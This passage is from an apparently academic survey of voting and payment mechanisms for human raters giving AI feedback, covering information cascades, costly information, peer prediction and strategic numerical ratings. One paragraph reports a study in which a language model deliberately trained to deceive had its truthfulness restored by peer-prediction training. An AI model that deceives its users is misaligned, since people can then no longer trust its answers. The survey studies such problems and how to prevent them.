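The second rater's case is harder. If the first vote was for A and his own signal is also A, his vote for A will start a cascade, and later votes will not reveal the remaining signals. Ali and Kartik prove that he still cannot gain by voting for B to keep the later raters voting on their own signals. His false vote could change the result if the next two raters also voted for B and started a cascade on it. But that would require two signals for B, which would only balance the two signals for A that he knows of, so he has no reason to prefer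 B in any case where his vote matters.

The result still holds if some voters, besides wanting the better option to win, also want their own vote to be right or the winning margin to be large. It requires that no voter is worse off when others choose correctly, that all voters apply the same standard of proof, and that all know how reliable the signals are. An early vote can start a cascade even if it does not count towards the total. For example, a practice rating that a developer later discards could start one if later raters see it.

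Neither paper shows which equilibrium real people would choose. Voting by one's own signal gives the group better results, but it requires the third rater to vote for an answer she thinks is probably wrong. Joining a cascade only requires her to vote for the answer she thinks is right. Ali and Kartik count this in their equilibrium's favour because it is compatible with naive voters who never consider whether they are pivotal. A later section describes laboratory tests of such models.

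### A small cost or a small wish to win

The incentive to vote by one's own signal is also small, so other motives can easily override it. Once A has three of the five votes, the remaining raters cannot change the result, and even a slight motive unrelated to it can determine how they vote.

One such motive is to save effort. The option to abstain does not matter by itself, since Dekel and Piccione show that their equilibria survive it. But Marco Battaglini's *Sequential Voting with Abstention* (2005) adds a cost of voting, however small, and finds that hidden and visible votes then generally have no equilibria in common. For example, voting by one's own signal fails in a visible vote among five people, because anyone who sees a score of 3–0 will abstain to save herself the trouble. In a hidden vote, she does not know the score. There is a 15% chance that the other four are split 2–2, and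 her vote is then right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. She will therefore vote if the cost is less than about 5% of what the right result is worth to her.

Battaglini also finds that the hidden vote's only symmetric equilibrium makes better use of what people know than any equilibrium of the visible vote, if the number of votes needed to win is chosen well and the cost of voting is small. Raters who must label every item cannot abstain, but they can skip the reading and copy earlier labels. The next section covers this case, in which the signal itself is costly.

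Voters may also want to be on the winning side. Callander (2007), in *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting*, studies an infinite sequence of voters who want the better candidate to win but also like to vote for the winner. He finds an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to start eventually. It can start later than a standard cascade, which begins after the first one or two votes, because each voter might decide the election, and so some keep voting by their own signals for longer.

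In the example with five raters, the third rater will vote for A if being on the winning side is worth more than about 11% of what the right result is worth to her. Her expected gain from voting for B is about 10% of the value of the right result, because her vote has a 16% chance of mattering and then makes a 60-point difference. Voting for A instead puts her on the winning side in the other 84% of cases. With eleven raters, her vote is less likely to matter, and this threshold falls to about 3%. A modest bonus for agreeing with the majority could easily be worth more than that to a rater who will never use the chatbot.

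In his doctoral thesis, *Voting and Electoral Competition*, Callander (2002) says that bandwagons arise only if voters have this wish to back the winner. In Ali and Kartik's equilibrium, bandwagons arise without it, so the claim seems to hold for his model rather than for voting in turn in general. The wish is not always harmful. Callander finds that hidden voting is better in close races, but that visible voting is better in lopsided ones because bandwagons occur. If one answer is plainly better, people who follow the leader will mostly choose that answer.

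### Choosing when to vote

So far the order of voting has been fixed. If people may choose when to vote, someone with a stake in the result can try to exploit those who follow the tally. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) studies this with online polls and blockchain governance in mind. Its smallest case has two rounds and three voters. One voter wants a proposal to pass and another wants it to fail. These two each value a win at 1 and a loss at −1, and voting subtracts between 0 and 1 from their payoff. The third has no preference and votes for whichever side is ahead, or tosses a coin if the sides are tied.

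If this follower votes only in the second round, the other two should vote in the first. Suppose the proposal's supporter votes early and her opponent waits. She leads 1–0, and the follower then gives her a second vote, so she wins. If her opponent votes early, she must do the same or the follower will side with him. When voting is easy enough that both would vote anyway, voting early instead of late raises her expected payoff by exactly the probability that the follower turns up. One of the paper's theorems also describes the two voters as indifferent about voting early, but its formula for the difference in payoffs shows a clear advantage to voting early.

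If the follower may vote in the first round, committed voters can do better by waiting. An early vote cannot influence him then, because he has nothing to follow yet, while a voter who waits can see whether her vote is needed. Yaish and colleagues find equilibria in which both committed voters wait until the last round. If the cost is 0.8, for instance, a waiting voter responds 80% of the time when she sees a single vote against her side, but adds her own vote only 20% of the time when she sees a single vote for it. In simulations, everyone waited only when the average cost was at least 0.57. In other equilibria, voters choose at random between voting early and voting late.

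The cost of 0.57 is measured relative to the stake, so even a minute's reading may be large by comparison for a rater who barely cares which answer wins. Two limits are more serious. The follower's behaviour is an assumption, though one based on studies of real polls, and raters usually label items when a system assigns them. A rater could use this strategy if she were free to pick items from a queue that displayed the current votes. To promote a certain kind of answer, she would do best to look for items that had no votes yet and that undecided raters were likely to reach later.

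### What a rater would have to care about

The pivotal-voter argument applies to AI feedback only if a rater cares more about whether the panel's decision is right than about her own record. Many raters have little reason to. If a developer checks each person's labels against an expert's, the third rater does best to report A, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the expert will say A. If the developer pays for agreement with other raters, she has even more reason to report A. In both cases, she is closer to the person in the standard cascade than to Dekel and Piccione's voter.

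She must also know the decision rule and trust later raters to report their own evidence. A developer can make this easier by adding annotators when the first ones disagree, as in the procedure described earlier. The fifth annotator can then tell that the vote is split, so she doesn't need to imagine being pivotal to see that she should rely on her own evidence.

Finally, there must be a threshold at which one vote changes the result. If a developer averages the reports or fits a reward model to all of them, each report shifts the outcome slightly whatever the other raters report, so a rater learns nothing from the fact that hers matters. She may still have a good reason to report B. If the developer treats every report as independent evidence and she wants an accurate reward model, he needs her to report her own signal. But she would have to know how he uses the reports and be willing to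 name the answer she thinks is probably worse.

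## Theory: costly information and pay for agreement

In the models so far, raters received their evidence without effort, even in Battaglini's model, which included a cost of voting. A real rater has to read a long answer, check its claims or run its code before she has a view, and she may decide to rely on someone else's view instead. A developer then has to worry about whether she gathers any evidence, as well as whether she reports it.

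As in the earlier example, the two answers are equally promising and signals are right 80% of the time. Now each of three raters chooses whether to look, meaning to study the answers properly, which gives her a signal at a cost $c$. A rater who does not look learns nothing. The majority decides, and each rater values a right decision at 1.

### What a second look is worth

If nobody sees anyone else's report and all three look, the majority is right with probability

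$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

A rater who expects the other two to look can toss a coin instead of looking herself. The others agree 68% of the time, and then her vote changes nothing. They split the other 32% of the time, and then looking raises the chance of a right decision from 50% to 80%. Looking is therefore worth 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096, and she will skip it if it costs more than that.

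The raters could instead report in turn and see earlier reports. Suppose the first looks and reports A. If the second looks and also gets signal A, the vote is settled and the third has no reason to look. If the second gets B, the third looks and breaks the tie. As noted earlier, a majority of three is right equally often whether votes are hidden or visible. But with visible votes the third rater looks only 32% of the time, so the panel needs 2.32 looks on average instead of 3, almost a quarter fewer.

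This depends on the second rater looking. If he copies the first report, A wins and is right 80% of the time. If he looks, the chance that the winner is right rises to 89.6%, so his look is also worth 0.096. At a cost of 0.15 he copies, and the third rater copies too because the vote is already settled. Only the first rater still looks, because her report now decides the outcome and a look is worth 0.3 to her.

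| Arrangement | Average looks | Majority is right | Votes that end 3–0 | A 3–0 verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, all look | 3 | 89.6% | 52% | 98% |
| Visible, a look costs less than 0.096 | 2.32 | 89.6% | 68% | 94% |
| Visible, a look costs 0.15 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the three labels match, but only the first rater has evidence of their own, and the developer cannot tell this from the labels. The copied labels are still truthful in the sense used so far, because the second and third raters do think A is probably better.

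Hiding the reports would not necessarily help at this cost. If the other two raters toss coins, they split half the time, so a look is worth 0.5 × 0.3, exactly its cost. If they sometimes look, a look is worth less than it costs. So in any equilibrium where all three behave alike, nobody looks and the panel is right half the time. The raters could do better by agreeing in advance that one will look while the other two give opposite reports. When later raters can see earlier reports, this division of labour arises without any agreement.

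### Designing a committee that does its homework

When a look costs 0.15, copying is better for the second rater but worse for the panel. His look would be worth 0.096 to each of the three raters, or 0.288 in all. The third rater would sometimes have to look too, to break a tie, so the total cost to the panel would be 1.32 × 0.15, or about 0.2.

*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) describes information in a committee as a public good, since it benefits every member no matter who gathers it. The members are identical, and they gather costly information before they vote. They gather less than would be best for the group, so a good voting rule has to give them a reason to gather information as well as combine what they find. Persico shows that requiring a large majority or unanimity to overturn the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is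 accurate enough. This holds for any voter preferences and any cost of information.

A possible explanation is how often a rater's vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome. Suppose seven raters decide whether to release an answer that is sound. Under unanimity, a rater's vote is pivotal only if the other six approve. Under majority rule, it is pivotal only if the other six split evenly. If signals are right 60% of the time, a vote is pivotal in about 5% of cases under unanimity and 28% under majority rule. If signals are right 95% of the time, the figures are 74% under unanimity and 0.2% under majority rule. Unanimity may therefore remove most of the reason to check for raters whose checks are unreliable, even though it has the advantage, shown by Dekel and Piccione, that voting order hardly matters.

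*Information Acquisition in Committees* finds that the best number of raters can rise or fall as signals become more accurate.

A developer can also ask raters one at a time without showing them what the others said, rather than asking everyone at once. In *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, Gershkov and Szentes (2009) find the best possible scheme for a group whose members want the same thing. The organiser picks people at random and asks them one at a time to gather information and report it. She doesn't tell them what others have reported or how many people she has already asked. Gathering information and reporting it truthfully is then an equilibrium.

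The panel of three shows what this ignorance achieves. Suppose the developer stops after two matching reports and otherwise asks the third rater. For every item, she asks one first rater, one second rater and, on average, 0.32 third raters. A look is worth 0.096 in each of the first two places and 0.3 in the third. A rater who does not know her place therefore values a look at

$$\frac{0.096 + 0.096 + 0.32 \times 0.3}{2.32} \approx 0.124.$$

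A rater who doesn't know her position in the sequence will acquire information at any cost up to 0.124, while a rater who knows he is second will do so only up to 0.096. A third rater who knows she is breaking a tie has a much stronger incentive to acquire information than she needs, and hiding positions spreads the excess incentive across all raters.

This is not enough when a look costs 0.15, but the developer can also end the collection early at random. If she accepts the first report without further checks in two cases out of seven, each rater has to consider that hers may be the only report. A look is then worth 0.15 on average, which just covers its cost. The panel is right about 87% of the time, compared with 80% when reports are visible, and uses slightly fewer than two looks per item.

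The full solution has a similar structure. Gershkov and Szentes consider schemes that always choose the option the collected reports favour. In the best of these, the organiser decides once her confidence reaches a threshold that falls with each report. This scheme is optimal among all schemes when signals are imprecise enough, but not when the cost of information is very low.

A simple argument more generally favours not telling raters about earlier reports. If a rater would gather information and report it truthfully whatever history she was told, she will also do so when she doesn't know the history. The reverse isn't true, so a developer who reveals the history has more conditions to meet. Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, proves a version of this for advisers who compete for a job. A client with a private hunch consults them in turn, hires one and follows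 his advice. She does best to reveal nothing and to hire as soon as the remaining advisers could no longer change her mind.

Shen's advisers also have a reason to lie that a panel with shared interests lacks. Honest advice usually puts an adviser in the majority, which is probably right but has many candidates for one job. A false recommendation puts him in a smaller group that is less likely to be right, but he has a better chance of the job if it is. That better chance matters only when he is pivotal, which is rare, so honesty is normally the better strategy. It may not be if the client overrates her own hunch, because advisers can then gain by guessing what she already believes. In some cases no scheme produces the efficient decision, however easy the information is to get. The client can solve this problem by inviting enough advisers.

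The case for asking people in turn is weaker when they want different things. In *Information acquisition and voting with heterogeneous experts*, Tan and Wen (2020) study a planner who chooses among biased experts. Her best sequence alternates between experts with extreme, opposing biases, each time picking one who disagrees with the currently prevailing view. Mildly biased experts are best if she asks them all at once, which can give a better result than any sequence when information is easy to acquire.

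*An optimal voting procedure when voting is costly* (Bognar, Börgers and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2014) considers voters who already know which of two options they prefer, but for whom voting takes effort. Having them vote in sequence saves some of that effort. In a very simple version of this problem, the best procedure names a default option and counts abstention as a vote for it. People vote in turn until one side has a large enough majority, and the required majority shrinks as the vote goes on.

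### Betting on the result

Another remedy keeps the voting rule and pays people for predictions. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) want to find out how much a population would value something unfamiliar if people took the trouble to learn about it. Their main example is a company forecasting demand for a new chatbot before its launch.

The standard way to ask people how much they would pay for a product is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. Each participant names the most she would pay, the company draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than the amount she named. Her answer affects whether she buys but not the price, so she has no reason to misstate it. However, she also has little reason to study the product before answering.

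Camara and colleagues show that the resulting average can be worse than no survey at all. Suppose each person has an even chance of valuing the product at 1 or 0. A free demonstration is equally likely to show each person her true value or to impress everyone, and nobody knows which has happened. Someone who comes away impressed should estimate her value at 2/3. The survey average is therefore about 2/3 when the demonstration impresses everyone and about 1/3 when it is accurate. The true average is 1/2 in both cases, which the company could have calculated without a survey.

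Their solution adds a bet. In the first stage, each participant predicts the average of the other participants' reports, and in the second she gives her own report. The company pays for the prediction by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which she expects to earn most by stating what she believes. Although the mechanism has two stages, she submits both parts together and sees nobody else's report. Her own report does not count towards the average she bets on, so she cannot win the bet by misreporting. If later participants could see her report, she might be able to win by influencing theirs.

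To see why the bet makes people learn, suppose a product has a common value of either 1 or 0, and each person's taste adds or subtracts 1. If the others have all learned their own values, their average will be close to 1 or close to 0, and a participant needs to predict which. She can do this by learning her own value, because a value of 2 or 0 means the common value is 1, and a value of 1 or −1 means it is 0. If the bonus is large enough, learning her value is worth the cost.

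If people's values have nothing in common, the bet gives a rater no reason to learn, but the company does not need her to, because raters' mistakes are then unrelated and cancel out in a large average. The bet therefore encourages learning only when ignorance would push everyone's reports in the same direction.

The bet does not always work. In the same example, if nobody else learns anything, the others all report 1/2, and a participant can predict that perfectly without studying the product. So it is also an equilibrium for nobody to study the product. Camara and colleagues show that giving people a little information at the start, such as whether they like the product at all, can eliminate this equilibrium, though not in every case.

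The first theorem applies when the company wants to minimise the squared error of its estimate, for which it needs the population's average value. In the best equilibrium, the mechanism gives the right answer. In every equilibrium, it does at least as well as a company that knew everything the participants knew at the start and asked them nothing. The second theorem shows that for many other quantities, including the share of people who would pay a given price, no mechanism can guarantee even this minimum in every equilibrium. A developer could therefore use such a bet to estimate an average score, but would have no comparable guarantee for the share of people who would find an answer acceptable.

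The third theorem gives the same two guarantees for a choice between two options. In the special case where everyone cares equally strongly, the mechanism is a majority vote with a bet on the margin and a tiny chance that one random voter decides alone. This also removes the earlier puzzle about pivotal voters. A voter who has learned her own value votes for it, whatever a close vote might imply. If she chose not to learn it, that was because she could not have used it to predict the margin, and so she can't infer anything about her value from a close vote either.

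The theorems apply as the number of participants grows without limit. The bonus for each prediction grows with it, because the planner does not know how hard people find it to learn. If the planner knew this, a fixed bonus would be enough. Camara and colleagues leave tight budgets, small samples and experimental tests to later work, so their results give no guarantee for an item with three to five raters.

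### Paying raters to agree

Most developers cannot check whether a preference label is right, so they may be tempted to pay raters for agreeing with each other. With the 80% signals used above, two raters who look and report honestly agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If raters cannot see each other's reports, one who guesses matches an honest colleague half the time. Looking therefore raises the expected payment from a matching bonus $b$ by $0.18b$, and a rater for whom looking costs 0.15 will look if the bonus is above about 0.83.

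If the colleague's label is visible, copying it guarantees a match and takes no effort. A larger bonus strengthens the incentive to copy. Suppose the first rater reported A, and the second has made an unusually careful check that favours B and is right 90% of the time. He now puts the probability that B is better at 69%. Reporting A would be a strategic misreport, but it earns him the bonus for certain. If the first rater expects the others to copy her, she has no reason to check either, because her label will match theirs whatever it is, so three matching labels may not be based on any rater's evidence.

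Paying raters for simple agreement does not always reward honesty, even when their reports are hidden from each other. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that it does so only if each rater, whatever she has found, thinks a colleague is most likely to have found the same. Suppose 90% of answers are acceptable and signals are again right 80% of the time. A rater who finds a fault should still put the chance that the answer is faulty at only 31%, and the chance that her colleague will report a fault at 38%. She therefore does better to report that the answer is acceptable, and if every rater reasons this way, nobody reports faults.

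Researchers in peer prediction look for better payment formulas. One of these, the peer truth serum, divides the payment for a match by the label's usual frequency, so matching on a rare label pays more. In the example, honest raters would report faults 26% of the time. Someone who finds a fault can expect 0.38/0.26, or about 1.5, for reporting it and 0.62/0.74, or about 0.8, for hiding it, so honesty now pays more.

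Correlated agreement scores each rater by comparing her labels with a colleague's. She gains a point if their labels match on the same question and loses one if her label on that question matches his label on a different question. A rater who calls everything acceptable gains and loses points equally often, so she earns nothing on average.

Both formulas work only if raters cannot see each other's labels. The average payments below assume two equally common labels and signals that are correct 80% of the time.

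| Payment formula | Guesses without looking | Looks and reports honestly | Copies a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Peer truth serum | 1 | 1.36 | 2 |
| Correlated agreement | 0 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Under every payment formula, a later rater who can see an earlier label does best by copying it, which takes no effort. Peer prediction assumes that two people who have not communicated can agree more often than chance only if they noticed the same thing. A visible label lets them agree by copying instead, and more reliably than by reading. The standard models therefore assume that each rater has only her own private signals when she reports.

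Recent versions relax other assumptions but keep this one. Zhang and colleagues point out that most formulas maximise a rater's average payment, whereas many employers pay a bonus only above some threshold. In the example with faulty answers, the peer truth serum pays most when both raters report a fault. An honest rater receives that top payment on 10% of items and one who always reports a fault receives it on 26%, so a rater would lie if only the top payment counted.

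They therefore look for formulas under which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any threshold. One option is to turn the score into a lottery ticket for a fixed prize, but this makes payment depend more on luck and less on care. Their own formula, called enforced agreement, fixes in advance how often each of two labels may appear. If a rater uses one label too often, the system flips some of those labels at random, so she cannot gain by favouring the common one. With more than two labels, honesty still maximises average pay but no longer guarantees the best chance of reaching every threshold.

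Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, design a payment for rankings and name RLHF among its uses. They pay a rater according to how many pairs of items she and a colleague put in the same order. Although this rewards simple agreement, it can still favour honest rankings. If nobody knows anything about the items beforehand, no order is more likely than any other, so a rater who thinks one response is better should expect her colleague to think so too. Ranking honestly then gives her the best chance of reaching any payment threshold.

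A rater meets this condition if she has no prior information about either response, but not if she knows that one came from a stronger model or that colleagues nearly always prefer the longer answer. With that knowledge, she may do better to report the expected order. Raters could also agree to rank the response on the left first, and Chen and colleagues need to rule out such conventions for their strongest result.

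Peer prediction also works, in principle, when the raters or respondents are not people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a language model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was deliberately trained to deceive, even when the predicting model was about sixty times smaller. The theory treats each model's honest answer as private and assumes that the models share expectations about one another. A second theorem drops the assumption of shared expectations but requires a large and varied pool of models.

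As far as Camara and colleagues know, every peer prediction formula has equilibria in which people do not tell the truth, and such formulas can fail when people choose what to learn. For instance, raters might all judge answers by length, which takes a second to check. Two raters who do this will agree far more often than two who try to judge accuracy.

### Scoring early reports against later ones

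A developer who wants raters to build on one another's work needs visible reports, and therefore a payment that copying cannot earn. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose one. Raters arrive in turn, see all earlier reports and state a probability, for instance that an answer contains misinformation. After each report, the collection ends with a small fixed probability. The organiser then treats the final report as a stand-in for the truth and pays each earlier rater for improving on the report before hers. If the last report is $r$, the previous one was $q_{t-1}$ and hers is $q_t$, she receives

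$$r \ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}.$$

A rater who repeats the previous report earns nothing, because both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. If the first rater has put 80% on A, a second rater who looks will move this to 94% or 50%, depending on what she finds. Her expected payment is about 0.13 if the final report comes close to the truth, and the organiser can multiply this by any amount to compensate her for looking. If all raters file the same report regardless of what they know, they all earn zero.

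Letting raters see earlier reports also gives them a reason to exaggerate. The final rater learns from the reports she sees, so an exaggerated report can pull hers in the same direction, and the formula pays more when both reports are confident. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having enough raters with independent evidence report afterwards. Their evidence outweighs the exaggeration, so an honest report earns the most. The last few raters have too few raters after them for this to work, so they get a flat fee. Because the collection can end at any time, a rater does not know whether she will be among them.

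The distance required makes the design hard to use on small panels. For signals that are right 80% of the time, the paper's formula for strict honesty requires six later raters. The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer may be enough in practice. But if the last six raters get a flat fee, nobody on a panel of three to five would be paid for accuracy. To score 14 raters on average, the organiser would need about 20 per item and a 5% chance of stopping after each report. Each rater would then have a 26% chance of receiving the flat fee.

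The theory also leaves out the problem that began this section. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that raters already have their signals, and that these are independent once the truth is known. They leave costly effort to future work, since raters who choose how hard to try may no longer have independent evidence. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because each rater expects later raters to be honest and informed. If she suspects instead that they will copy her, she expects the final report to be close to hers whatever she says, and she is again tempted to exaggerate.

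Srinivasan and colleagues describe empirical tests as the most important next step. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls "market" a misnomer for their design and classes it as sequential peer prediction. It also questions settling ordinary prediction markets on their own final prices. In one case, researchers did this because the replication studies that people had bet on were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected real results to determine their pay, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how people behave when they know that only other people's reports will count.

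The design also requires a question with a true answer. Raters can converge on whether a response contains a factual error, because each new check is evidence about the same fact. If the developer asks which of two poems a rater prefers, a later rater with different taste does not know the earlier rater's preference any better, and her report cannot replace it.

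## Theory: numerical ratings given after seeing other ratings

When raters differ in taste, as they might over two poems, there is no correct score. Each rater may want the group's score to be as close as possible to her own ideal score. Theorists usually assume that she already knows that ideal, so she learns nothing from earlier scores about what the answer deserves.

### The last rater's best report

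Suppose $n$ raters score an answer from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the mean. The last rater sees that the earlier marks add up to $S$, and she wants the mean to be $t$. If she reports $x$, the mean is $(S+x)/n$, which equals $t$ when

$$x = nt - S.$$

If this number is below 0, she reports 0, and if it is above 10, she reports 10. LeGrand and Cytron derive this rule in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, with sites such as eBay and Amazon in mind, where people can see earlier ratings before adding their own.

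In the earlier example based on Conitzer and colleagues, the other two ratings are both 6 and the rater wants the average to be 3. The formula gives 3 × 3 − 12 = −3, so her best report is 0.

If $m$ is the mean of the earlier marks, the same formula becomes

$$x = t + (n-1)(t-m).$$

The last rater starts from her honest mark and moves it away from the earlier average by $n-1$ times the difference between the two. If her honest mark is one point below that average, she should report two points below her honest mark in a group of three, and four points below it in a group of five. In a large group, a strategic last mark will therefore nearly always be 0 or 10. It will also have less effect, because one mark can move the mean by at most $10/n$ points, which is 3.3 points with three raters and 0.1 with a hundred.

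The last rater can sometimes determine the mean alone. Suppose three raters give marks from 0 to 10, and the last one wants a mean of 4. She gives a 1 if the earlier marks are 6 and 5, a 4 if they are 5 and 3, and a 9 if they are 2 and 1. She can do this whenever the first two marks add up to between 2 and 12, so within those limits the first two raters have no influence on the mean.

### What she gains by seeing the marks

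A rater who cannot see the earlier marks has to guess $S$, and a wrong guess can make her overshoot. Suppose the rater who wants a mean of 3 assumes the others gave two 6s and reports 0, but they actually gave a 3 and a 2. The mean is 1.67. An honest 3 would have made it 2.67, much closer to what she wanted.

To minimise the expected distance from her ideal, she should put her median guess for $S$ into the formula, a value that $S$ is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Her best report is then honest if she expects the others to agree with her on average. Hiding the marks works less well against a rater who knows she is usually the harshest on the panel, because she can exaggerate without seeing them.

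### When the other raters are strategic too

Suppose three raters with ideal scores of 8, 6 and 3 report in that order. The result depends on which of them are strategic and how far ahead they look.

| Who is strategic | Marks | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8, 6, 3 | 5.67 |
| Only the last rater | 8, 6, 0 | 4.67 |
| Only the first rater, who predicts the other marks | 10, 6, 3 | 6.33 |
| The second and third, each steering the average so far | 8, 4, 0 | 4 |
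| All three, who know one another's ideals | 8, 10, 0 | 6 |

We find the last row by working backwards. The third rater will give a 0 if the first two marks add up to 9 or more. The second rater knows this, so to get a mean of 6 he needs the first two marks to add up to 18. He gives a 10 if the first rater gives an 8, and an 8 if she gives a 10. She cannot get a mean above 6 either way, so her honest 8 is as good as any other mark. The same reasoning gives a mean of 6 in all six voting orders.

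In the fourth row, the second rater sees an 8 and gives a 4 to bring the average down to 6, without accounting for the rater still to come. If the same three people rated in the opposite order, they would give 3, 9 and 10, with a mean of 7.33. The result therefore depends heavily on who comes last when raters steer only the average they can see.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, study the average when everyone votes at once and knows the others' ideals. They show that only one result is possible in equilibrium. Everyone whose ideal is above it gives the highest mark, and everyone whose ideal is below it gives the lowest. This result is the median of the raters' ideals and $n-1$ evenly spaced fixed numbers. For three raters on a scale from 0 to 10, the fixed numbers are 3.33 and 6.67, so the result here is the median of 3, 3.33, 6, 6.67 and 8,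 which is 6.

This is also the median of the three ideals, but the two can differ. LeGrand and Cytron give the example of a film that five critics rated 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.716 and the median is 0.8. If these were the critics' ideals and all five were strategic, the mean would be 0.7.

### Is it better if everyone is strategic?

When the raters' ideals are 8, 6 and 3, the mean moves only 0.33 from its honest value if all three rate strategically, but a full point if only the last rater does. This example suggests, but does not establish, that a developer should worry less when everyone rates strategically than when only a few do, because exaggerations in opposite directions cancel out.

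Ideals of 5, 5 and 0 give the opposite result. The honest mean is 3.33. The last rater's honest mark is already 0, so she cannot exaggerate, and the mean stays the same if only she is strategic. If all three are strategic, they can give 5, 10 and 0, and the mean rises to 5.

The effect of exaggeration depends on how much room each side has for it. Renault and Trannoy point out that raters with central ideals have the most power when honest opinion is close to one end of the scale, because their opponents have almost no room left to exaggerate. For large groups, they show that if the honest mean is $\mu$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the strategic mean lies between $1-\sqrt{1-\mu}$ and $\sqrt{\mu}$. An honest mean of 0.5 can therefore become anything from about 0.29 to 0.71. They call this gap of 0.21 between the honest and strategic means the largest possible, but their formula allows a gap of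 0.25 when the honest mean is 0.25. For example, if half the raters on a scale from 0 to 10 wanted a 5 and the other half a 0, the honest mean would be 2.5 and the strategic mean 5.

Whatever mean each rater wants, there is some group of raters who would move the mean at least as far if only they were strategic as it would move if everyone were. Suppose the mean rises to 6 when everyone is strategic. The raters who want 6 or more could raise it at least that far if the rest were honest, because an honest rating cannot be lower than the 0 that a strategic opponent would give. A developer who expects one organised faction might therefore want its opponents to be able to respond. But if most raters would otherwise be honest, enabling all of them to exaggerate could make the bias worse.

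People may also exaggerate less than these models predict. Renault and Trannoy report that the first experiment on the average rule, by Marchese and Montefiori, found no strong misrepresentation and that the results fell between the honest and the strategic predictions.

Dropping the highest and lowest marks before averaging doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose four raters have given 2, 5, 6 and 8, and the fifth wants the average to be 4. If she reports 4, the middle three marks are 4, 5 and 6, with a mean of 5. If she reports 0, they are 2, 5 and 6, with a mean of 4.33.

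### Why the median works

The median removes this incentive if a rater's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that she always prefers the nearer of two results on the same side of her ideal. She can still dislike a result two points too high more or less than one two points too low.

If three raters give marks of 8, 6 and 3, the median is 6. The rater who gave the 3 would like a lower result, but any other mark below 6 leaves the median unchanged, and a mark above 6 raises it. Similarly, the rater who gave the 8 would like a higher result but cannot raise the median, and the rater who gave the 6 already has the result she wants. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) uses the same argument and notes that it also works for the lowest mark, or the mark at any other fixed place in the order.

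*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies all the rules of this kind that treat raters alike and are efficient, meaning that no other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates the theorem: each such rule takes the median of the $n$ reported ideals and $n-1$ numbers fixed in advance, called phantom voters. If half of the phantom voters are at each end of the scale, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median of the reported ideals.

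The strategic mean is therefore also one of Moulin's rules, with its phantoms spread evenly along the scale. LeGrand and Cytron propose using it as the rating rule. Raters submit marks, and a computer works out the mean that would result if they all exaggerated as effectively as they could. The raters then have nothing to gain by exaggerating. If five raters give 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the ordinary median is 0, which doesn't reflect the two 10s at all, while this rule gives 4, the same as the mean. But the rule doesn't always stay close to the mean. For honest marks of 5, 5 and 0, it gives 5, while the mean is about 3.3.

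The median no longer protects against strategic rating if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose a rater most wants the median to be 9, so that the developer will use the answer as a model for others. Her second choice is a 1, so that he will discard it, and her last choice is a 5. If the earlier marks are 1 and 5, an honest 9 makes the median 5, whereas a false 1 makes it 1.

An even number of raters can also create a reason to misreport if the developer averages the two middle marks to get the median. Suppose the marks so far are 2, 4 and 8, and the fourth rater wants the final result to be 5. Her honest mark of 5 gives a median of 4.5, while a false 6 gives 5. The developer can prevent this by always taking the lower of the two middle marks.

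### What visibility does to the median

Seeing the earlier marks changes none of this for the last rater. Those marks are fixed by the time she reports, and honest reporting was already her best reply to any marks the others might give.

Honesty is no longer an earlier rater's best choice against every possible strategy, because later raters can now make their marks depend on what they see. Suppose the first rater wants a 6, the second wants an 8, and the last wants a 3. The last rater adopts an odd plan of giving an 8 if the first mark is a 6, and her honest 3 otherwise. If the first two raters are honest, the marks are 6, 8 and 8, with a median of 8. If the first rater says 5 instead, the marks are 5, 8 and 3, and the median is 5, which is closer to the 6 the first rater wants.

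Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, show that this stronger guarantee survives exactly when no participant's reaction to what she has just learned about another could make that person better off lying. In one of their examples, two voters choose among left, middle and right. Left or right wins only if both voters report it, and otherwise the middle wins. The guarantee survives if the second voter learns whether the first reported the middle. A first voter who prefers the left, then the middle, gets one of those two if she is honest and the middle or the right if she lies, so she can't do better by lying, however the second voter reacts.

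A finer scale removes this protection. Suppose two raters use a scale from 0 to 10, and the result is the median of their ratings and a fixed 5. The first rater wants an 8, and the second would give a 0 after seeing an 8 but a 10 after seeing a 7. The result is then 5 if the first rater honestly gives an 8, but 7 if they falsely give a 7, which is closer to what they want.

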